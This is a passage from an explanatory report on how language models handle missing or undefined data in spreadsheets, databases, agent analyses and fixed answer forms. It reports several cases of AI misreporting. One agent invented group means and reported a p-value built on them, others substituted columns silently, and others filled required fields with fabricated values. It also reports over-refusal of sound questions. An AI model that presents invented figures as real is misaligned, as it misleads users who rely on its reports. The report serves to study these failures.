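A user may also ask about a file and forget to attach it. *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reports a test of a similar situation, in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's earlier o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

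That is much better than any model did on the broken spreadsheets. An important difference is that a model with no chart has nothing to work from, whereas the test by Shi and colleagues always left at least one file, so the model could still open something and calculate. Missing files led to more valid refusals than any other defect, but about 65% of those trials still had no valid refusal. This figure is rough because only 32 questions involved missing files.

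One of these questions asked how many people appeared in both of two lists. The lists originally had 30 people in common, but the researchers removed one of the lists. Qwen3.6 27B noticed that the file was missing, wrote code that printed an overlap of zero in that case, and answered "0". A blank or an error might have prompted the user to look for the file, but zero is an ordinary answer to the question.

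### Longer analyses

Most of the questions so far need only a few steps. In a longer project, the data may look complete at first, but an early check may show that a later calculation would be invalid. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 simulated industrial projects with this structure. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, a standard sequence in quality engineering.

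One common task is to calculate a capability index, which compares the variation in a manufacturing process with the limits a product must meet. By convention, a process has no defined capability until engineers have used a control chart to check that it is stable. If the process drifts, the formula still returns a number, but that number does not describe how the process will perform. A table can therefore contain enough data to calculate the index without defining the capability of the process.

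The researchers built pairs of projects with the same decision point but different data, so that continuing is right in one and wrong in the other. In nine of the tasks, a program withholds the data for the next step unless the earlier check has passed. In 40 others, the agent already has all the data and must stop or switch to a different analysis on its own.

On average, the agents chose correctly in 92% of the cases where they should have continued and 19% of those where they should not. No model exceeded 25% in the cases where it should not have continued. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so this is stronger evidence about recent systems than the spreadsheet tests. But the study dates from October 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer versions since.

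Most of the gap is not due to arithmetic errors in the checks. Agents computed the relevant check correctly in 272 of the decisions where they should have held back, but took the right course in only 71 of those (26%). In 174 of the errors, the failed check appears in the log before the analysis it ruled out. As with the reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested, having the relevant information often did not change what the model did.

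The 19% figure is strict, however, because running a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore had certified quality experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents without knowing which model wrote them. Of 32 reports on decisions that the automatic scorer had marked wrong, 17 stated a forbidden conclusion or recommended something that the failed check ruled out. The other 15 withheld the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted. The full sample also included decisions that the scorer had marked right, and it gives a rate more relevant to people who read only the report. From it, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of all decisions where an agent should have held back, with an uncertainty interval from 31% to 61%.

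Telling the agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the job had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate when it should have stopped rose from 17% to 44% without that drop, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's did not improve. Twelve of the 13 models still succeeded in less than half of the cases where they should have stopped, so pressure to complete the task explains only part of the failure to stop.

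The rates also vary with the field and the instructions. In 16 genetics tasks of the same design, three OpenAI models correctly withheld a result in 62 of 72 cases when the instructions included the protocol. Some of these tasks concerned genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants linked to a disease and can mislead if the groups being compared differ in ancestry. When the instructions included only the numerical thresholds and not the consequences of failing a check, correct decisions at the ancestry check fell from four out of six to none. These counts are small, but they are a reason not to treat 19% as a general rate for data analysis.

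An agent can also make a missing figure harder to notice by using an invented one in further calculations. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 100 research tasks drawn from published papers and examined the code and logs as well as the final reports. In one task, an agent running MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several feeding trials. Its tool for reading web pages reported that it could not read or estimate the means, measures of spread and p-values in one source because they were in image-based tables. The agent wrote group means into its code anyway, deriving them from verbal descriptions and an assumed weight gain for the control group.

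From these inputs the agent calculated standardised differences between the groups and reported a significant negative effect at the 15% dose, with a p-value of 0.047. A p-value like this should reflect the variation between measured animals, but some of the means behind it came from the agent's assumptions. Fei and colleagues classify the case as borderline because the agent also used some real reported values, labelled the step a "reconstruction" and at one point declined to fabricate data. However, its main conclusion still depended on the invented figures.

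Invented results of this kind varied widely between systems. Fei and colleagues recorded them in three of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. The category covers any fabricated metric, table or chart, whether or not missing data prompted it, and each system ran each task only once. The low counts for the Claude models suggest that outright fabrication may become rarer as models improve, and stronger models have since been released. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave no valid refusal in 82% of trials in the spreadsheet test, so a model that seldom makes up data may still often calculate figures from real cells that do not support them.

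## What goes wrong when a model turns the question into a database query?

In the spreadsheet tests, models could open the files and use any method of calculation. When the data is in a database, a model usually leaves the arithmetic to the database software. It first matches the words of the question to the schema, which lists the tables and columns and how they relate, and then writes a SQL query. The database runs the query, and the system reports the result, often as a sentence.

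Trouble starts at the matching step if the question asks for something that the schema does not contain. Suppose a database holds the clinic table under the name `clinics`. Here are four questions that it cannot answer, each with a query that a model might write:

```sql
-- What is the average waiting time?
SELECT AVG(waiting_time) FROM clinics;
-- Error: no such column: waiting_time

-- How many new patients did North have?
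SELECT distinct_patients FROM clinics WHERE clinic = 'North';
-- 80

-- How many urgent referrals did the clinics make?
SELECT SUM(referrals) FROM clinics;
-- 15

-- What is North's efficiency score?
SELECT 1.0 * visits / distinct_patients FROM clinics WHERE clinic = 'North';
-- 1.5
```

The first query fails visibly. The second substitutes a similar column, the third omits the word "urgent", and the fourth uses an invented formula. The other three run normally because each is a correct query for a different question. North could have had anywhere from 0 to 80 new patients. The database receives only the SQL, so it cannot detect that the query doesn't match the question.

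The last step then hides the substitution by attaching the question's wording to a number that measures something else, as when a system reports that "North had 80 new patients." *AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent semantic error, in which the query runs but its result has the wrong business meaning. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) points out that many people who rely on such systems cannot inspect the SQL, and that the wrong answers have the same format and confident phrasing as the right ones.

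### When the error message disappears

An error about a missing column does not show whether the data are absent or stored under another name. *SERL-SQL* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked for a column called Date when the database had one called CreationDate. Many systems therefore send the error back to the model and ask for a corrected query, which is sensible if the right column exists. If it does not, the model may keep trying until it finds a column that lets the query run. A retry that replaced `waiting_time` with `visits` would return 90, a plausible number of minutes.

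In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) tested a loop of this kind, with up to three retries, on 99 questions about a cancer biomarker database. The loop eliminated database errors but produced more incorrect results, which shows that a system can look more reliable because its mistakes have become harder to see. The test does not show how often a retry invents a number for an undefined quantity, because all 99 questions were answerable.

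The same mistakes occur when a correct query exists. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) attributes 20 errors to the model it examined, 12 of which involved misreading what the schema required. In one, the model calculated an average price per item by dividing the sum of the prices by the number of items, although each price was already per item. If a customer buys two items at $3 and one at $6, the average is $4, but that formula adds $3 and $6 and divides by three, which gives $3. Researchers can catch such an error by comparing the result with that of a reference query, but no reference query exists for an undefined quantity.

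Business questions give a model many chances to make silent errors. Pan and colleagues found that one set of retail questions relied on 46 business concepts that the database schema did not capture. *GROUND* (2026) lists a made-up formula for customer lifetime value as a hallucination in its own right. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), 14 of the 86 answers that passed a set of automated checks were still wrong.

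### Questions with no correct query

Sullutrone and colleagues call a question unanswerable if it has no correct query and ambiguous if it has two or more. The number of correct queries can differ from the number of values in V, as the clinic table shows.

| Question | Correct queries | V |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at North | None | 0 to 80 |
| North's efficiency score, with two formulas on file | Two | 1.5 and 5.8 |
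| Distinct patients at East | One | 1 to 60 |
| South's completion rate | One | Empty |

In the last two rows, the query is correct and would give the right figure for North, but the data do not define the quantity for East or South. A test that checks only whether a correct query exists would count both questions as answerable. Most text-to-SQL tests focus on the schema and the wording of the question, so they provide little evidence about blank cells and zero denominators, where the result depends on how SQL handles nulls.

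It is also hard to prove that no correct query exists. Sullutrone and colleagues had three language models try to write one for each question and discarded the question if any model succeeded. All three models failed on the remaining questions, but a cleverer query might still answer some of them.

When a question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user to clarify it. The eight models in that study did so in 41% of conversations about ambiguous questions when they had to categorize the question themselves, and in nearly all such conversations when the researchers gave them the correct category. Even then, the final query was right for only 32% of the ambiguous questions on one dataset and 40% on the other.

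### How often models notice a flawed question

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD, two standard text-to-SQL benchmarks, with flawed versions. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the flawed questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 58% of GPT-5.1's drafts, and human reviewers rejected 65% of the rest. For 200 pairs, the researchers instead kept the original question and withheld part of the schema.

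They gave both versions to 16 models with three different prompts. The base prompt told the model to generate SQL, but the answer form allowed an empty query and had a field for reasons. The implicit prompt added that the question might contain errors and that the model must check whether it was valid. The explicit prompt stated that the question was flawed, which was true only half the time. The table shows the percentages for seven of the models and the average for all 16. "Caught" is the share of flawed questions in which the model pointed out a flaw, and "SQL" is the share of sound questions for which it wrote a query.

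| Model | Base: caught | Base: SQL | Implicit: caught | Implicit: SQL | Explicit: caught | Explicit: SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 | 98.4 | 67.3 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2 | 93.8 | 89.8 | 45.5 | 97.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7 | 100.0 | 71.7 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5 | 99.2 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 96.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
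| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 99.9 | 70.2 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.7 | 99.8 | 58.6 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| Average of 16 | 31.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 52.3 |

Without a warning, the models caught less than a third of the flaws on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 49.2%. Newer models tended to do better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 28.1%, and GPT-6.1 Sol caught considerably more than GPT-5.4.

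These rates overstate how well users would be protected, because a model could get credit for a caveat in the reasons field while still writing a query. A system that runs the SQL and displays only the result would never show that caveat. Lin and colleagues also scored the models on withholding SQL for flawed questions, where 100% means they always withheld it. The average under the base prompt was 17.7%.

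Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the replies to flawed questions. On a sample of 2,160 replies, their verdicts on whether a model had caught a flaw closely matched those of two people. Both judges were among the models tested, but excluding their verdicts on their own replies changed the averages by less than 0.1 percentage points. A greater limitation is that the researchers made up the flaws to fit their categories, and real users may make different mistakes.

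### The cost of a warning

The implicit prompt doubled the detection rate, but the models also wrote SQL for fewer sound questions. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions had problems. If the average rates from Lin and colleagues applied to 1,000 questions with that mix, models given the implicit prompt would catch about 71 more of the 200 flawed questions but decline about 68 more of the 800 sound ones. Some of the declined questions would have received a wrong query anyway, so users would lose about 49 correct answers.

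Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong number does compared with a refusal. Wu notes that TrustSQL, another benchmark, lets users set the penalty. Models also varied widely around the average. With the same warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for nearly every sound question, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 caught more flaws but wrote SQL for fewer than half of the sound questions.

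The explicit prompt raised detection above 90%, but many models also rejected sound questions. GPT-5.4 wrote SQL for only 21.9% of them and Qwen3.5-397B for almost none. These low rates may come partly from the prompt, which asked for an explanation of the problem instead of telling the models to generate SQL. The models' stated verdicts are therefore a fairer measure of false refusals, but on average the models called only 32.1% of the sound questions valid. Llama 4 Maverick wrote SQL for 97.4% of the sound questions while calling most of them invalid.

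A high detection rate means little when the prompt states that every question is flawed, since a model can achieve it by accepting that claim. Few developers would use such a prompt, so the results for sound questions are best read as a measure of suggestibility, not of how often the models would reject sound questions in normal use.

Some false refusals came from taking the schema too literally. DeepSeek V3.2 declined to find the most common first name because the table stored full names, although SQL can extract the first word of each. Qwen3.5-397B would not count the tweets posted on Wednesday because the schema did not show whether the column contained full day names or abbreviations. There is some basis for that concern, since a search for "Wednesday" would return zero if the column contained "Wed". A person would look at a few rows first, but the models had to answer in a single reply.

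### Which flaws are hardest to see

Lin and colleagues sorted the flaws into four categories with nine subtypes. They report results by subtype only for the implicit prompt, averaged over all 16 models.

| Category | Flaw | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The question contradicts itself | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 97.2% |
| Contradiction | The question conflicts with the schema | An actor's email address, with no such column | 92.3% |
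| Beyond ability | SQL cannot do the task | A forecast of next Wednesday's tweets | 90.0% |
| Beyond ability | The answer needs outside knowledge | Oscar nominations, in a database without them | 86.1% |
| Missing premise | A concept matches nothing in the schema | The number of "impactful reviews" | 75.7% |
| Missing premise | The question omits a condition | Prices on "that day", with no day given | 61.1% |
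| Missing premise | Part of the schema is absent | A character's powers, with no link between the two | 58.6% |
| Expression error | The wording is ambiguous | The product with the "highest sales" | 24.2% |
| Expression error | The intent is unclear | "The situation" with a user's followers | 19.3% |

The database lacks necessary data in both the email example and the example about powers, but the models caught 92.3% of flaws like the first and 58.6% of those like the second. GPT-5.1 created the first kind by changing the question to ask for something the schema did not contain. The researchers created the second kind by keeping an ordinary question and removing part of the schema it needed. The remaining schema still covered the right subject, so a model could find tables that seemed to fit.

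Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, had already found that removed columns are hard to detect. They trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to sort questions into answerable ones and four unanswerable types. They made questions unanswerable by removing columns that the correct query needed. They also removed irrelevant columns from the schemas of some answerable questions, so that a missing column did not always mean the question was unanswerable. The model's detection of missing information was measured by F1, which combines the share of cases it caught with the share of its detections that were correct; a perfect score is 1. It scored 0.74 without those answerable questions and 0.49 with them, because it had partly relied on schemas looking incomplete.

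The 58.6% figure is less certain than the others because those 200 questions did not go through the same review. The remaining schema might still have been enough to answer some of them, in which case a model was right to write a query. This is difficult to check because Lin and colleagues could not recover the reduced schemas for their later analysis of failures.

### Missing columns, missing values and ambiguous columns

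Saxer and colleagues also wrote a set of 80 unanswerable questions, OncoMX-NAQ, for the cancer database. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and the researchers selected ten of each of eight kinds. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, which is much older than the best model Lin and colleagues tested. When the model's prompt contained only rules about when to decline, it detected 37% of the unanswerable questions. Adding examples of answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to nearly 80%.

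With those examples, the model caught almost every question about a missing column, half of those about missing values and at most three in ten of those with an ambiguous column. Much of the difference arises because the prompt included the schema but not the data. When a question is about a protein's 3D structure, the model can check the list of columns and find that none contains it. This case resembles the email example, so the high score does not conflict with the 58.6% for partly withheld schemas.

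A "missing value" here is a value that the question mentions but no row contains, not a blank cell. One question asks which genes are overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues. The database records tissues, so the question fits the schema, and only the rows show that none of the tissues is Martian. A query for a list would come back empty, which might alert the user, but a query for a count would return zero, which is an invented number unless the records are complete.

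People have the same difficulty when they cannot see all the data. In *PRACTIQ*, Dong, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed SQL experts the schema and some values from the tables, then asked them to classify questions. The experts often classified questions about absent values as answerable because they assumed the value was in the database but not among those they were shown. Overall, they chose the right one of nine categories 88% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77% on the full dataset when the researchers supplied the relevant values.

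A question can also match too many columns instead of none. For example, "score" in "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" could refer to more than one column. Saxer and colleagues found that the model often picked one that fitted and wrote a query without recognising the ambiguity. The model needs only one match to write SQL that runs, so it would have to check for other matches after finding the first to recognise that the question is ambiguous.

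Picking a column can be reasonable if the reply discloses the choice. The judges in the study by Lin and colleagues gave credit only if the model flagged the question as flawed, so a reply that openly ranked products by revenue could count as a miss. The low rates for ambiguity therefore reflect some reasonable behaviour as well as undisclosed guesses.

The OncoMX-NAQ results are rough because there were only ten questions of each kind. They may also be too favourable, since the unanswerable examples in the prompt came from the same set of 80 questions and the researchers chose the ones most similar to the question being tested.

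An earlier system, Zeng, Lin and colleagues' *PHOTON* (2020), flagged, before running any SQL, questions it could not translate. It correctly classified questions as translatable or untranslatable 87.6% of the time on a test the researchers had built by swapping or deleting words and columns. It also checked that the columns in each query belonged to the tables the query named. On the clinic table, that check would reject `waiting_time` but accept `distinct_patients` as a substitute for new patients.

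### What models put in place of the missing data

One of the flawed questions from Lin and colleagues asks how many serious allergies a patient has. The table contains a code and a description for each allergy but does not record how serious it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the descriptions that contained "serious" or "severe". If the descriptions only name the allergy, that query returns zero, and a reader could conclude that the patient has no serious allergies. GPT-5.4 noted that the table had no severity field and then counted all the patient's allergies. ChatGLM-5.1 gave a grounded refusal, explaining that severity was missing and writing no SQL.

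Lin and colleagues measured how common such substitutions were by having GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,000 failures, counting a label only if both models agreed. In 72.6% of the failures (81.0% under the base prompt), the tested model had added an unsupported assumption, such as an invented threshold or a substitute for missing data. In less than 1% of the failures, it had dropped an explicit condition without replacing it, but the labelling rules excluded vague terms such as "serious", so this figure misses some dropped words. The sample left out questions whose schema was partly withheld.

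Under the explicit prompt, unsupported assumptions fell to 31.1% of failures, while 58.1% involved a false claim that information was unavailable or that the question could not be answered. For example, a model might treat the few sample rows in its prompt as the entire database and report that a value does not exist. Such a reply contains no invented number, but it may send the user looking elsewhere for data that the database already holds.

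## Why do models produce a number instead of stopping?

In the text-to-SQL failures that Lin and colleagues examined, the models usually filled the gap with an assumption, even though the answer format allowed them to return an empty query. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Tests and training may reward guessing, training for step-by-step reasoning may make models less likely to decline, and some output formats do not allow a refusal. Most of the evidence comes from general knowledge, mathematics and text, and not all of it applies equally well to undefined quantities.

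### Scoring that rewards guesses

Most tests mark an answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* formalizes this with a binary grader, which gives every response 0 or 1, gives at least one response 1, and gives every abstention 0. However uncertain the model is about the correct answer, some response has a chance of scoring 1, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Giving a model a search tool does not change the incentive, because a guess can still score when the search fails.

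The paper traces the first hallucinations to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it failed to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This helps explain why models produce plausible details, but it fits tables poorly, because the prompt contains everything a model needs to see that South has no completion rate.

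The scoring argument also needs adjusting, because a binary grader must give some response the point, and no number could earn it for South's rate. The extension below is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Let u be the chance that the quantity is undefined, and p the chance that the model gives the right number if it is defined. Suppose that right numbers and correct refusals each earn 1 and all errors earn 0. The expected scores are

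answering: (1 − u)p  
refusing: u

so answering wins while u is below p/(1 + p). If p is 0.8, the threshold is 0.44. At u = 0.4, a model that maximised its score would answer, earning 0.48 on average instead of 0.40. Yet 40% of its answers would be invented numbers, and another 12% would be wrong figures for quantities that the table does define. Even a model that never miscalculated would keep answering until u reached 0.5.

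A penalty lowers the threshold. If every wrong number loses λ points and a wrong refusal still scores 0, answering wins while

u < ((1 + λ)p − λ) / (1 + (1 + λ)p)

| Correct refusal earns | Wrong number loses | With p = 0.8, answering wins while u is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4 or more | Never |

If training contains no undefined questions, u is always zero and refusing is never rewarded. Without a penalty, answering scores better than refusing whenever p is above zero. With a penalty, the model learns to refuse when it is unsure, but it still gets no practice at recognising that an answer does not exist.

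The relevant u is the probability that this particular question is undefined, given what the model has seen in the table. How much a missing column name raises u depends on how often a missing name meant an undefined question in training. Suppose that the requested column name has no exact match in 90% of undefined questions and in 10% of defined ones, where the data are stored under another name. If 10% of all training questions are undefined, a missing match raises u to 0.50, which is above the threshold of 0.44, so refusing is the better policy. If only 1% are undefined, a missing match raises u to 0.08, and the model does better to look for a similar column.

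A model trained only on solvable problems will usually treat missing information as a difficulty to work around. This may be why the reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested often identified that information was missing but answered anyway.

The argument describes an ideal test-taker, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* leaves open whether existing models adjust their answers to a stated penalty. Some models respond to instructions that give credit for stopping. In industrial projects simulated by Peng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did so, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not.

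Models can also keep answering when a guess earns no more than abstaining. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) examined a training method that rewards a model for stating accurate confidence in its answer. When the stated confidence is zero, abstaining and answering wrongly earn the same reward. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, a Llama model trained this way stated zero confidence on 32.6% of questions but abstained on only 6.9%, so it usually gave an answer even when it estimated no chance of being right. A Mistral model trained the same way abstained often enough to reduce its accuracy, so models can differ in how readily they abstain even when the reward is the same.

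### Training for reasoning

Developers improve mathematical reasoning partly through reinforcement finetuning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this affects refusals. They trained four small models on competition mathematics. The reward was the same as in the illustration, with 1 for a right answer or a correct refusal and 0 for anything else. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

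When all the training problems had solutions, a refusal could never earn the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The other models also refused less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already failed to refuse 70% of these problems before training, so the training strengthened an existing tendency.

The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable. It could delete or blur a necessary fact, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The altered version omits the starting number. After standard training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased. Erasing 37 from the numbers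 27 to 44 does give the right average, but so does erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69. V therefore contains both 7 and 37, and the altered problem gives no basis for choosing between them.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with altered ones had a large effect on three of the four models. The table shows percentages after standard training and after training with the replacements.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Altered competition problems refused | Correct on school word problems | Correct on 2023 AMC competition problems |
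|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The share of altered problems had roughly the effect shown in the illustration. When 1% of problems were altered, Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer than 20% of unanswerable problems. It refused about 80% when the share was 10%, and 95% when it was 30%. The smallest model needed a share of 30% before it refused reliably, perhaps because it was worse at telling answerable problems from unanswerable ones. Raising the share also lowered accuracy. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 45% of the answerable problems, down from 55%.

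Some of that loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed, often because the problem still had an answer. Training on such problems would reward the model for declining to answer questions it could solve.

Shi, Zhao and Song also report that the new habit of refusing spread to general knowledge. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. But all five of their answerable test sets were mathematical or scientific, so the results do not show whether the model had also begun to refuse factual questions it could answer. The reward did not require the model to explain its refusals, so a model could earn it by saying "I don't know" to every problem that looked unusual.

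Kirichenko and colleagues made a broader comparison using AbstentionBench, the collection of 20 datasets introduced earlier. They tested s1.1 against Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 against Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model that its developers made from the second, an ordinary model. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often when they should have. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where such models excel, on questions from which the researchers had deleted the necessary context.

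Longer reasoning did not make s1.1 abstain more often on unanswerable problems. The researchers cut off its reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and made it answer. With more reasoning, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Some of the extra abstentions after shorter reasoning may have occurred only because the model had not reached an answer yet. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, while the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

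The intermediate steps often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Because the benchmark counts a caveat as an abstention, some of the 24% drop may reflect lost caveats rather than more invented numbers. A missing caveat still matters to the user, who usually sees only the final answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found evidence that reasoning training is not the only cause. They tested Tülu 3, whose developers published copies of the model from successive stages of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, reduced abstention. But the questions most like those about a missing column were ones whose context lacked a necessary detail, and on these, abstention fell most sharply in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate example replies. The researchers suggest that the examples included too few such questions.

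Imitation can teach a model to repeat a specific number. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found that one model trained on financial text wrote "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its outputs, even when the inputs were unrelated. This kind of training teaches a model which number to write without ever making it decide whether to write one. The paper does not yet identify which training examples produced the habit or what triggers it.

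Reasoning training probably does not have to reduce refusals. Developers have relied on it heavily since 2024, yet Claude Opus 5.5 caught more flawed database questions than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5 answered fewer questions about missing charts than o3, an earlier reasoning model. The companies may have added unanswerable questions to their training, as Shi, Zhao and Song did, but neither comparison isolates the cause of the improvement.

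### Forms that leave no room for a refusal

Software often needs a model's reply in a fixed form, such as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields the answer must fill. Many services enforce the schema while the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

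Suppose a model has to report East's number of patients and gives a probability of 0.97 to null (the JSON symbol for an empty value), 0.02 to "4" and 0.01 to "2". If the field accepts only numbers, the software removes null and the answer starts with "4" two times out of three. The developer receives a number, although the model would almost always have left the field empty without this restriction.

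*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how much the answer format affects whether models make things up. The main test gave 13 models 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form with an escape value, or in a form with required fields and no escape value. An escape value is a permitted entry, such as "insufficient_evidence" or null, that lets a model complete the form without making a claim. The fields were for a sentiment label from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a typical reaction. The table shows the percentage of trials in which seven of the models made up a reaction.

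| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Required fields, no escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the clearest effect. In prose, it nearly always said that it had no replies to judge from, and when it had an escape value, it always used it. When the fields were required and there was no escape value, it made up a reaction in all 40 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the required format every time and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields. That is honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat the reply as an error.

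Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. This is convincing for GPT-5.5 but not for most of the other models, because nine of the 13 made up a reaction in at least 82% of the prose trials, which involved no form. The 100% rates are also partly a result of the experiment's design. A model that fills every required field with a permitted value has fabricated something by definition, so the last column mainly measures whether models break the form.

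A second test used 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment label in all 20 cases, for example inferring frustration from one ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. But it never made up a customer quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. None of the three Claude models fabricated anything in any format. Claude Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they were not simply avoiding the task.

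### Do the results carry over to numbers?

None of the *PhantomFill* fields required a number, so applying its results to numeric fields is an inference. Like the sentiment label, though, a numeric field has no room for a disclaimer, which is the most important similarity. If the clinics' software required a number for South's completion rate, GPT-5.5 would probably supply one. A number can also do damage that a label cannot, because if a model enters zero as a placeholder, a spreadsheet will include it in the average.

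Developers can easily create a field that must hold a number by accident. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that every field is required and that developers must explicitly allow null if a value may be absent. In the guide's example of a weather form, the unit of temperature can be null, but the temperature itself must be a number between −130 and 130. A model with no weather data could return null for the unit but would still have to give a temperature. The service reports safety refusals outside the form, but the guide describes no equivalent for missing data. It warns that a model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases, but a field that accepts only numbers can't hold either.

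Some benchmarks even instruct models to enter a value when they cannot find one. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests the extraction of data from images, tells models to use a default for any required value they cannot find, or the first permitted value if the schema lists permitted values but sets no default. A reader could not tell such an entry from one the model had found. Checking that the output fits the schema does not help either, since *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models with over 97% schema compliance got between 17% and 31% of the values wrong.

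The closest work on numbers is in document extraction, where Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 370 business documents, including tax forms and invoices, in *ExtractBench*. They describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms, and they give credit for a correct null. But each type of document has only one schema, so the benchmark does not show what would happen if the same blank field no longer accepted null. Its main accuracy score also combines correct nulls with correct values of every kind. Neither *ExtractBench* nor *PhantomFill* includes a direct test, which would ask for the same undefined quantity in prose, in a numeric field that accepts null and in one that does not.

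### How well escape values work

Adding an escape value to every field helps only if models use it, and in *PhantomFill* only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so reliably. The nine open models that Usman tested fabricated values in 60% to 100% of trials even with that option.

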